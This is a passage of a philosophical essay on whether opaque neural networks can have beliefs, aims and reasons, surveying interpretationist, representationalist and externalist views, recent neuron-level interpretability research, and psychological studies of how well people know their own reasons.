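David Lewis wanted to give the interpreter much more information. Lewis (1974) supposed that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including the masses and charges of his particles, his physical history, and which events in him depend on which others. The task is then to work out his beliefs, desires and meanings from these facts. Davidson's interpreter cannot tell apart two people who would behave alike in every circumstance, but Lewis's can also examine how each of them produces the behaviour. Stalnaker, in *Lewis on Intentionality*, calls Lewis's strategy the most explicit and well-developed internalist one he knows of.

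In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) later admitted that he had stated the problem too individualistically, because Karl is not the only creature of his kind. Likewise, to learn what an odd state in one network is for, it may help to know what similar states do in other networks trained in the same way.

Nobody will ever have all the physical facts about a human being. But Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that we can come close with an AI system, since researchers can record its weights, activations, inputs and outputs. He proposes that they try to build a "thought logging" system, which would turn those records into a running list of what the network believes and wants. One entry might read "Goal: I win this game of chess", and the next might be a judgement, with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move will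 win. Chalmers regards this as a long-term project. We have most of the physical facts about the network, which are what Lewis starts with in Karl's case, but we have no complete theory of how to get from them to its goals.

### States with the right content and the right job

Representationalists go further than Lewis and say what the interpreter should find inside. On their view, to want something, a system must have an inner state that represents that thing and plays the right part in causing behaviour. Jerry Fodor held a strong version, on which beliefs and desires are formulas in a "language of thought" written in the brain. According to Dennett, Fodor thinks the pattern we see in people's behaviour is a blurred copy of a much cleaner pattern in their heads.

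The best argument that there are sentences in the head, as Dennett presents it, is that it is hard to see how else a brain could handle so many situations. A small increase in the number of situations that a machine must handle tends to make its design enormously more complicated, yet a finite brain learns new words and skills almost without limit. It presumably uses some compact system of representation, and human language is the only good model we have for one. Dennett thought this argument made the idea worth investigating but did not show that it must be true. A bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them, and many small processes in a brain might similarly produce orderly behaviour. He insisted that someone can doubt that there are sentences in the head and still accept that people have beliefs.

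A representationalist also need not claim that representations are sentences. Chalmers sorts theories of what a state represents by whether they appeal to the information it carries, to the use the system makes of it, or to both. Some neurons in the visual system fire when there is an edge at a certain angle, which is a reason to say that they represent such edges. But carrying information is not enough for having aims. A network might contain a state that represents an earthquake, and whether the network expects the earthquake or is trying to cause one depends on what that state does. Roughly, a system wants an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true.

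Opacity most weakens claims about a system's aims on the representationalist view. Whether the system has the required internal state doesn't depend on anyone knowing about it, but the state is hidden, and behaviour is only indirect evidence for it because other mechanisms might have produced the same behaviour. Representationalists would also have a problem if a distributed network had no separate states to fill the required roles.

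### History and surroundings

*Making AI Intelligible*, by the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, opens with the example of a network called SmartCredit. It gives a woman called Lucie a score of 550, and her bank turns down her mortgage application. When she asks what makes that number a measure of her creditworthiness, the bank shows her ten layers of 128 neurons with about 150,000 connections between them, which doesn't help her understand. Cappelen and Dever contrast SmartCredit with a few lines of code that test whether 5009 is prime by trying to divide it by each smaller number. We can see from that code why its output is about primes. Because nobody can give a similar explanation for a network's outputs, some people conclude that they are about nothing.

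Cappelen and Dever think such people are looking in the wrong place. We could examine a banknote under a microscope without finding what makes it valuable, because its value comes from how people treat it. Similarly, *externalists* hold that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's history and surroundings. Two people whose brains work identically may have thoughts about different liquids if one grew up around water and the other around something that only looks like it. SmartCredit's number is about credit because its makers trained it to match the scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. They could have trained the same initial network to judge people's politics from the same sort of data.

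This is a good answer to Lucie's question, but it isn't an account of aims. A score can be about credit risk without SmartCredit wanting the bank to lend wisely. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge that they have explained how the system can say that Lucie is high-risk, not why she is. A more ambitious externalist might add that training gives a network its aims, much as natural selection gave hearts the function of pumping blood. But suppose a random number generator happened to print the exact weights of a strong chess network. The copy would play just as well without ever having been trained. I think most of us would find it odd to say that only the original was trying to win, though an externalist could insist on it.

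Externalism also changes which kind of opacity matters. On this view, the weights alone can't show what the network's states are about, so being unable to read them matters little. It may matter a great deal if the company won't disclose its training data or nobody kept a record of it.

### Giving a reason

In notes he dictated to students in Cambridge in the 1930s, Ludwig Wittgenstein distinguished giving a reason for an action from stating its cause. We find a cause by forming and testing a hypothesis, but we give a reason by showing a route that leads to the action, as we might show the steps of a calculation. His student Elizabeth Anscombe took a similar view of Aristotle's account of practical reasoning, in which a person moves from a want and a fact to an action. In a passage Dennett quotes, she wrote that the account would generally be absurd as a description of mental processes, and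 that it describes "an order which is there whenever actions are done with intentions". When Anna says that she took the umbrella because of the rain, she is fitting her action into this order rather than reporting on her neurons, so she doesn't need to know anything about them.

Like Zerilli with his town council, Cappelen and Dever point out that people can give reasons without knowing how brains work. They find it "exceedingly tempting" to conclude that such knowledge is irrelevant as well as unnecessary. We should resist that conclusion, because knowledge of how something works can be relevant even when we can manage without it. People can tell the time without knowing how a clock works, but someone who opens the case may find that the clock stopped yesterday and its hands happen to point to the right hour.

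Davidson raised a related difficulty in 1963. Suppose Anna knows it will rain but takes the umbrella only because it matches her coat. The rain would also make sense of her action, but it is not why she acted. Davidson argued that the difference between the two reasons must lie in what caused her to act. A follower of Anscombe could reply that it lies in what Anna would have done in other circumstances, for instance whether she would have left the umbrella at home if she had been wearing a different coat. On either view, further facts could show that the reason an agent gives, or that we give on its behalf, is wrong. On Davidson's account, some of those facts may be about the agent's internal workings.

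### The thermostat

These views differ on very simple machines. Dennett was willing to grant a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold, and even fewer desires. He then took most of this back, because a thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and if we connected it to different equipment, it could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. At most, he thought, it believes that some quantity is too high or too low.

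Dennett then imagined giving the thermostat an eye that can spot people shivering, enough geography to work out that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable supplier. With each addition, the device needs more complicated machinery, and there are fewer other jobs it could do without a redesign. Eventually it seems natural to say that it has beliefs about heat and about this particular room, though Dennett saw no precise point at which this becomes true. The example also shows that his view depends more on a system's internal workings than it first appears to, since only a machine with a rich internal organisation could behave in such a variety of ways.

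Others, such as the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, would exclude some systems. His *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposed a "unity condition". An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many signals, and probably no single chemical explanation covers all of these cases and no others. "It wants food" does cover them, so we learn something from it that we wouldn't learn from the chemistry. The thermostat seems to fail this test, because one simple mechanism explains every time it turns on the heating. Chalmers is more permissive. He suggests that a thermostat may represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70, without having beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense.

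We can understand a system completely, as we do a thermostat, and still disagree about whether it wants anything. Better tools for interpreting networks therefore won't settle every argument about their aims.

### A machine that looks up its replies

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold a sensible typed conversation without working anything out. In his example, programmers have written down every sensible conversation of up to an hour. You type a sentence, and the machine searches the list for a conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When you answer, it searches for a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. Its lines might include a question about your holiday, a later mention that you hate flying, and good reasons for taking the train.

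Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence of its own, and that the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. If he is right, two systems could behave identically even though only one has reasons for what it says. This is awkward for anyone who thinks a system has beliefs and desires whenever the intentional stance predicts its behavior well. Lewis and the representationalists can accept Block's conclusion more easily, since they can say that the machine has the wrong internal structure. An externalist can say that the machine's sentences are about trains and holidays because the programmers meant them to be, which makes the sentences meaningful without giving the machine any desire to help the user.

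One reply is that nobody could build a machine that looks up every reply in a list. Suppose that at each of 30 turns you could type any of 1,000 sensible things. The list must provide for 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, different series of remarks, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Dennett thought the brain must have some compact way of avoiding this same explosion of possibilities. Any real machine that can talk about anything for an hour must therefore work out most of its replies.

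Block's point still holds, because even an impossible machine can show that talking sensibly and having reasons are different things. But a language model with a trillion weights is far too small to be Block's machine, so when it converses well on new subjects, we can infer that some internal organisation generates its answers, though not that this organisation includes aims. The model may still have memorised particular passages, so it is reasonable to ask whether it worked out or recalled any given answer, which may be hard to tell without inspecting the model.

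### Applying the views to language models

Some writers compare language models to libraries or photocopiers, which pass on what people have written without having any thoughts about it. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this view bibliotechnism and partly defend it. If a photocopier prints the word "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet because a human author used it to refer to him. They argue that even a completely new sentence from a language model can get its meaning from the human writing the model was trained on.

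A name that the model has just invented is harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them and state true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet supporting the third estate, took part in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. This is evidently Robespierre, and probably no one had ever called him Marion Starlight before, so the name can't have got its reference from the training text.

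Perhaps the name "Starlight" came to refer to Robespierre because of the people who trained, built or prompted the model, or who read its output. Lederman and Mahowald doubt all of these explanations. For example, if a random process had happened to produce the same prompt, they think the name would still have referred to Robespierre, although no user would have meant anything by the request. It is simpler to say that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre, and this also predicts how it would answer further questions about Starlight. For an interpretationist, the success of this explanation is direct evidence that the model has intentions.

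How much this example should change our minds depends on how likely we think interpretationism is. Suppose we give it a 30% chance of being right. Suppose also that the example raises the probability that models have intentions from 50% to 80% if interpretationism is right, and makes no difference if it is wrong. Our overall probability should then rise by 0.3 × 30, or 9 percentage points. These numbers are only illustrative, and Lederman and Mahowald say that it would take much more work to establish how reliably models do this. A representationalist would point out that the list in Block's machine could include a conversation about Marion Starlight, and would want to know whether some state inside the model connects the name to Robespierre.

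List (2025) uses Dennett's idea in a more realist way in *Can AI systems have free will?*. List argues that an AI system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternatives to choose from and controls what it does. To find out whether it is an agent, we should ask whether we need to treat it as one to explain its behaviour well. Dennett tends to define agency by the success of such explanations, whereas List treats their success as evidence of agency, in the way that a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive.

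List declines to credit a thermostat or a chess computer with free will, because we can explain both well without mentioning choices. If a system were so complex that such explanations were practically impossible, he says, the case for treating it as an agent would be much stronger. Opacity would then count in favour of agency, contrary to what the sceptics say. But this can't be quite right. A storm is also too complicated for anyone to follow in detail, yet we learn nothing about it by supposing that it aims to reach the coast. And if we credited a network with agency only because we couldn't explain it otherwise, we would have to reconsider whenever interpretability researchers made progress.

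List's condition about control is more promising. He says that a goal controls an action if the system would not have acted that way without the goal, and would still have done so with the goal in other, similar circumstances. Suppose a chess program moves its rook to trap the enemy queen. If trapping the queen was its goal, the program would have moved something else without that goal. It would also still have moved the rook, given the goal, if an irrelevant pawn had stood one square further back. Whether the program meets this condition doesn't depend on how well anyone understands it. We can test whether the pawn matters by setting up new positions, but to remove the goal without changing anything else, we would probably have to intervene on the program's internals.

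On all of these views, a claim about a network's aims can be true even if nobody understands the network. The views differ on how much this lack of understanding weakens our evidence for such claims and on what we could learn by looking inside the network.

| View | Does opacity leave the truth of the claim untouched? | Does it weaken our evidence? | What would inspection add? |
|---|---|---|---|
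| Intentional stance | Yes. The pattern is in the behaviour, whether or not anyone has found it. | A little. We may miss situations in which the pattern breaks down. | Warnings about how the system will behave in untested situations |
| Radical interpretation from behaviour alone | Yes. The workings were never part of what makes the claim true. | No, as long as we can observe what the system does and in what circumstances. | Nothing essential |
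| Radical interpretation from all the physical facts | Yes. The physical facts settle the matter, known or unknown. | Yes. With networks, we have most of the facts and can't yet interpret them. | Evidence that counts alongside behaviour |
| Representationalism | Yes. The inner state exists or it doesn't. | Yes, a great deal. Behaviour is only an indirect clue. | Direct evidence of whether the state exists and whether it works as a goal or as a belief |
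| Externalism | Yes. Content depends partly on history and surroundings. | Unreadable weights do little harm, but missing training records do a lot. | Little from the weights alone, much more from the training data and the system's use |
| Reason-giving as a practice | Yes. A reason was never a report on the machinery. | Hardly, if we can question the system and watch what it does. | Possibly, which of two good reasons the system acted on |
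| Explanatory indispensability as evidence of agency | Yes. Agency is a real capacity, and the need for intentional explanations is only a sign of it. | It makes other explanations harder to find, which is weak evidence for agency at best. | A test of whether the supposed goal makes a difference to what the system does |

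## The case that distributed networks contain no separate reasons

Representationalists hold that having a reason requires an inner state that carries the reason's content and causes behavior. On that view, a network might lack reasons because it has no such states. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued for something close to this in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. Their argument doesn't depend on opacity, because their example is a network so small that all its weights would fit on one page. They thought that someone who understood how such a network stores information would see that it has no separate beliefs.

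### One reason at work while another stays idle

Philosophers call our everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want "folk psychology". According to Ramsey and colleagues, this practice commits us to *propositional modularity*, the claim that beliefs and desires are functionally discrete, semantically interpretable states that help cause other such states and, ultimately, behaviour. "Semantically interpretable" means that each state has a content, such as that the keys are in the fridge. "Functionally discrete" means that a person can gain, lose or use one of these states without the others. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the fridge.

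Alice wants to send some e-mails and to talk to her research assistant. She believes she can do both at her office, so she goes there. Common sense allows that she went only to see her assistant, and that her desire to send e-mails played no part this time. She still had that desire, and it might have taken her to the office if she had had nothing to discuss with the assistant. A belief can also play no part in a particular piece of reasoning. A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel has closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Either fact would show that the butler is lying, and we assume there is a fact about which one Clouseau relied on.

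Many older computer models of memory fit this picture well. In a semantic network, each stored proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A programmer can delete the node for "cats have paws" without changing anything else, or check whether a particular search reached it.

### Seventy-three numbers

Ramsey and colleagues built Network A, which worked differently. It had 16 input units, four hidden neurons and one output. The first eight inputs encoded an animal and the last eight a feature, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111 and "Dogs have paws" was 11000011 00110011. They trained it by backpropagation on ten true propositions and six false ones, until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. It also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in its training set.

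The network has 68 weights and five biases, and the information that dogs have fur must be somewhere in these 73 numbers. But every proposition goes through the same four hidden neurons. Many weights and biases contribute to each answer, and each weight or bias helps encode many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it "simply makes no sense" to ask whether the network's representation of a particular proposition played a causal role in an answer.

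They then trained Network B on the same propositions plus one more, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, we could point to the node for the extra belief. Networks A and B differ in many places, and none of the differences is the belief that fish have eggs. A third network, trained on a slightly different list, would differ from both. All these networks store the information that dogs have fur, but Ramsey and colleagues could see nothing else they shared that a theory of weights and activations could describe. In everyday thinking, by contrast, we treat people who believe that dogs have fur as a group we can generalise about.

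Ramsey and colleagues argued for a conditional conclusion about models that spread information widely over their weights, have hidden units with no comfortable symbolic interpretation, and describe thinking itself rather than the mechanisms that carry it out. If our best theories of human belief and memory turn out to be models of this kind, psychology faces an "ontologically radical theory change", which would support the conclusion that beliefs and desires do not exist. They meant a change like the one that got rid of phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Copernicus, by contrast, corrected what people believed about the planets without showing that there were none. Ramsey and colleagues did not try to show that our best theories will be models of this kind, and they noted that someone who finds the conclusion absurd could take the argument as a reason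 to reject the models.

We know that an artificial network consists of weights and activations, but we still have to ask whether they are the right level for describing what it does. A word processor consists of transistors, but it also contains sentences, and training might similarly build something more orderly out of weights.

### Replies from the 1990s

Some critics compared networks to computers, which may scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses. Someone who knew the system well could still erase that sentence and no other. Networks might also store beliefs separately, in a way that we can't see by glancing at the weights. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they couldn't rule this out and that such a discovery would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought it was up to the critics to show that it was likely. Their argument therefore depends partly on what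 later researchers find inside networks.

Other critics proposed looking for propositions in the activations of the hidden neurons. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its hidden neurons take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. We can treat these values as the coordinates of a point in a four-dimensional space and say that this point encodes the proposition. The space may be orderly even if the weights look disordered. For instance, moving in one direction might always mean "more like a dog", and two networks with quite different weights might arrange their points in the same way.

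Ramsey and colleagues replied that beliefs outlast patterns of activation. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it, whereas a network is in only one pattern of activation at a time. They also rejected the suggestion that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern, much as sugar is soluble even when it is dry. They argued that the same weights underlie all of a network's dispositions, so nothing in it corresponds to Clouseau's belief about the train being active while his belief about the hotel is idle.

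This is a good answer for Network A, but Network A is a poor test of Clouseau's case because it takes in one proposition, gives one verdict and never combines two beliefs to reach a third. When a language model reads about the butler, it computes some activations at the words about the hotel and others at the words about the train, and uses both later. It at least makes sense to ask which of them contributed to its answer.

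Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, offered a counterexample to the claim that activating the nodes and connections that encode one representation also activates every other representation they encode. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, describes their model as a very simple distributed network in which one representation can appear or disappear independently of the others. A sceptic may still doubt that anything that acts separately in such a model is truly distributed.

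Egan's own, more general reply is that a representation can have effects even if it is spread widely across a network and no separate part represents the proposition. Egan compares beliefs to the gene for sickle cell anaemia. Geneticists are right to say that the gene causes the disease, even if the complicated chemical structure that makes up the gene is not a significant unit in biochemistry. Something can be a separate cause at one level of description even if it looks like an arbitrary collection of parts at the level below.

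On Egan's view, folk psychology implies that beliefs are inner causes with contents, but implies nothing about how brains or networks realise them. Children attribute beliefs competently by about six, and there is no evidence that they have any opinion about how beliefs are realised. Requiring inner causes still rules out some systems. A robot whose every movement Martian scientists controlled remotely might behave just like a person, but its behaviour would not come from beliefs of its own. Radu Bogdan goes further and sees folk psychology as a social practice of gathering and sharing information about one another, rather than a theory of the mind's design.

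Egan is right that beliefs needn't be separate at the level of weights. But if Alice's wish to see her assistant caused her to act and her wish to send e-mails did not, that difference must appear somewhere. Egan does not try to show that distributed networks contain such differences, which would require looking inside them.

### Superposition and sparse features

When researchers first looked inside large networks, the behavior of single neurons seemed to support Ramsey and colleagues. One neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) found the individual neuron "not to be a natural unit for human understanding".

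The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that many concepts share the same neurons. As Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains, a network with 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 concepts if each neuron stood for only one. Combinations of neurons can represent more. Suppose two neurons represent the three concepts "dog", "car" and "Tuesday". "Dog" sets their activations to (1, 0), "car" to (−0.5, 0.87) and "Tuesday" to (−0.5, −0.87). These directions are spaced evenly around a circle. To read off a concept, we multiply each activation by the matching number in that concept's direction, add the results and ignore any negative total.

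If only "dog" is present, the totals are 1 for dog and −0.5 for the other two, so we read "dog". If "dog" and "car" are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87) and the totals are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so we can still read both, but more faintly. If all three are present, they cancel out and we read nothing. So the arrangement works as long as few concepts occur together. The first neuron is also confusing to study by itself, because all three concepts affect it.

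Researchers tried to untangle such mixtures with *sparse autoencoders*, second networks that translate a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuild the activations from the list. Each number is a "feature" and, ideally, stands for one concept. This was much like what the critics of 1990 had hoped for, with separate items at a higher level of description. But Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activations with the rebuilt version usually made a language model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

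### Neurons with one main job

Recent work has strengthened the case for analysing networks by their single neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. Cammarata had helped to find the original example, in which an image model seemed to hide a car feature among neurons for dogs. A second look showed that nothing later in the network recovered the car feature from those neurons.

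A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". In Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% or so had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures arise as a neuron's job grows during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

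Cammarata offers the 90% as a rough guide and says it depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before we ignore it. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give more detailed measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* for a related model that sends each piece of text through a few selected groups of neurons, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those groups, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. With these descriptions, another model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is fairly easy, since even "something about ships" would separate most sailing stories from random text. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced it with a simulation based on its description, which repaired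 73% of the repairable damage. They accept that some neurons do have unrelated jobs.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, examines what neurons contribute as well as what activates them. Each neuron in a language model multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to a running total that passes from layer to layer. Shone and Dunlap put these lists into words using the J-lens, a tool for finding the concepts a model is ready to express, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They tested their readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, and its output kept roughly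 the same meaning across most layers.

One neuron contributes the word "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its effect is the same in both cases, though it seems to have two unrelated functions if we look only at what activates it. An automated description of what activates it didn't mention "John" at all.

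One reason for caution is that the J-lens averages measurements from many places in a text, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some of these are noisy enough to corrupt the average. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) also warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that many interpretability methods give plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. The 90% would mean much less if the same audit gave a high figure for an untrained network.

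The number of neurons involved is another problem. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token, or piece of text, to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, although the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The group has not yet tested Cammarata's 90% figure, and its result doesn't contradict that figure. But even if each of the 286,000 neurons has one clear job, we can't tell from a list of those jobs which consideration decided the answer.

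### From concepts to beliefs and aims

If these findings hold for most neurons in most language models, Ramsey and colleagues' description of hidden units as uninterpretable doesn't fit those models. The rest of their argument could survive, because separate concepts don't guarantee separate beliefs. A belief combines concepts into something that can be true or false, which a single concept such as "John" can't be. Network A's input already kept concepts separate, since the same eight digits stood for dogs in every proposition about dogs, but Ramsey and colleagues couldn't find a separate state for the belief that dogs have fur.

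Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to be changed to make a model get a fact wrong. The "John" neuron contributes to at least two facts. So each fact involves many neurons and a neuron can serve several facts, which is very close to how Ramsey and colleagues described Network A. The important difference is that the neurons involved in a fact generally represent concepts related to it. This gives researchers some hope of working out which stored information a model used on a given occasion, a question that made no sense for Network A.

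It would still be difficult to tell which fact a language model relied on. We could give it Clouseau's evidence and ask whether the butler is lying. If we delete the sentence about the hotel or the one about the train, the model can still work out the answer from the other, so we can't learn from either deletion which fact it relied on when it had both. We would have to trace the activations from each sentence to the answer. Even then, we might not be able to measure exactly how much each fact contributed, because later layers respond to combinations of earlier results. The most precise answer may sometimes be that the model relied on both, as may be the case for Clouseau.

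Henry's lost memory suggests another test: whether we can remove one piece of knowledge and leave the rest intact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. This doesn't prove that the knowledge is inseparable from everything else, since better methods might succeed, but it does suggest that a model may stop giving an answer without losing the belief behind it.

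Aims raise a further difficulty, because a neuron that represents checkmate need not be part of a desire for it. To apply Alice's test, we would need to find two aims that favour the same action, remove one and see whether the other still produces it. Experiments that change a network's activations to redirect its behaviour come closer to this than cataloguing its concepts does. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to break models down completely into parts we can understand. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

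The argument that networks have no reasons because they lack separate beliefs also has consequences for people. Egan presumes that human beliefs and desires don't each correspond to a separate structure in the brain. If that rules out reasons, Alice had none for going to the office. If her reasons are instead separate only at some higher level of description, a network's might be too, and the way its weights store information doesn't rule that out.

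## How well people know their own reasons

According to the simplest version of the argument from opacity, a system has no reasons if nobody can find them. A common reply is that people would then have no reasons either, since nobody can trace a decision through a living brain and people are often wrong about why they did something. The point about brains is hard to dispute, but recent psychological evidence suggests that people are wrong about their own reasons less often than the most famous experiments implied.

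### Four identical pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson reviewed dozens of experiments and argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. They thought that when we are asked why we did something, we work out what would plausibly make a person do it, much as an onlooker would.

In one of their own experiments, presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, perhaps because shoppers tend to look at everything before choosing. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position. When asked directly whether position could have made a difference, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried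 glance that suggested they found the question strange.

These shoppers missed a cause of their choice, but it's less clear that they were wrong about their reasons. Suppose Carol handles the stockings from left to right, and the last pair feels softest to her because of that order. If she chooses it because it feels softest, then softness is her motivating reason, even though the pair is no softer than the others, just as rain was Anna's reason for taking the umbrella on a dry day. Position explains only why the pair felt soft. But if Carol took the last pair out of habit and thought of softness only when the interviewer asked, her answer is false. The experiment can't distinguish these cases. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related criticism that researchers have confused the causes of a mental process with the process itself.

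Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged other weaknesses. Shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, or might have been right that something else mattered more. The researchers had also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they predicted what would have an effect no better than their subjects did.

Their best evidence comes from a study that Nisbett ran with Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. Some files said that she was attractive, had excellent grades, had been in a car accident or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and some readers expected to meet her. The readers rated her and then said how each of these five details had affected their ratings. Their answers had a correlation of 0.94 with the real effects for her intelligence, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none.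 The correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11 for how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she seemed. People who had not read the file guessed how such details would affect their own judgments, and their guesses were about as accurate as the readers' reports on every rating.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a correct report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. This is a good test, but the correlations each compare group averages for only five details, so they are limited evidence.

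### Justifying a choice one did not make

A pattern across 52 shoppers also can't show which of them chose the far-right pair because of its position, since some would have picked it anyway. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) complained that nobody had a research programme that continued Nisbett and Wilson's article, even though it was enormously famous. Their remedy was a method that can detect when an individual gives a reason that cannot be true.

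In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph that the person had *not* chosen and asked why they had chosen it. Participants spotted only 46 of 354 swaps, or 13%, at the time, and at most 26% when everything they said in an interview afterwards was counted. They did no better when the two faces looked very different. Johansson and colleagues called this failure to notice the swap *choice blindness*.

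Most people justified the choice they hadn't made. Some of their reasons could apply only to the wrong face, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others could apply only to the original face, such as a nice smile when the woman in the photograph they were now looking at was solemn. Many, such as her nose or personality, were too general to assign to either. Three raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as the explanations of real choices.

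Johansson and colleagues noted that, on a radical reading, this casts suspicion on the ordinary explanations as well. But a witness who misremembers a face may sound as sure as one who remembers it correctly. We can't rely on tone to tell them apart, but it doesn't follow that both are wrong.

Other researchers have repeated the basic result, with varying detection rates. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a computer-based study of 32 people in Singapore, participants reported 17% of swaps immediately. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* found detection rates of 34% for neutral faces and 18% for sad ones, including swaps that people mentioned only later. Counting later reports can make a large difference. Three-quarters of the participants in Singapore had reported a swap by the end, and in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate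 Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents' detection rate was about 10% at the time and over 50% in retrospect.

Perhaps many people notice the swap and say nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this with a computerised task in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs and mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, without warning, the researchers gave them a sheet with all the pairs and asked which had been swapped. They correctly picked out 83% of the swaps they had not mentioned, with few false alarms. Some said they thought they had pressed the wrong key. Of the ten who never mentioned a swap, nine had assumed the swaps were part of the experiment. One of these people said "Huh? I did not choose that" and then gave reasons for the choice anyway.

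This is strong evidence that people can notice a swap without mentioning it, at least with memorable pictures. The evidence is weaker for faces, which the original experiment used. When 23 people chose between black-and-white faces, they later picked out only 29% of the swaps they had not mentioned. Their pupils still widened at those swaps, but their brains may have registered the mismatch without their being aware of it. Grassi and colleagues also accept that their results may not fully apply to a card trick, which is harder to dismiss as a computer error. Some people in the original experiment probably stayed silent out of politeness or because they doubted their memories, but we don't know how many.

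### What people get right

Modern methods also allow a fairer version of Nisbett and Wilson's test. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between pairs of rental homes that differed in nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. The participants then said how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. If someone keeps choosing smaller homes with less traffic, for example, traffic probably matters more to them than size.

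The average correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 in a study of films. When Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, their average guess was 0.44. The studies' participants were also more accurate than outsiders, who saw all of a participant's choices and earned more money for more accurate answers. The outsiders' average correlation was lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films.

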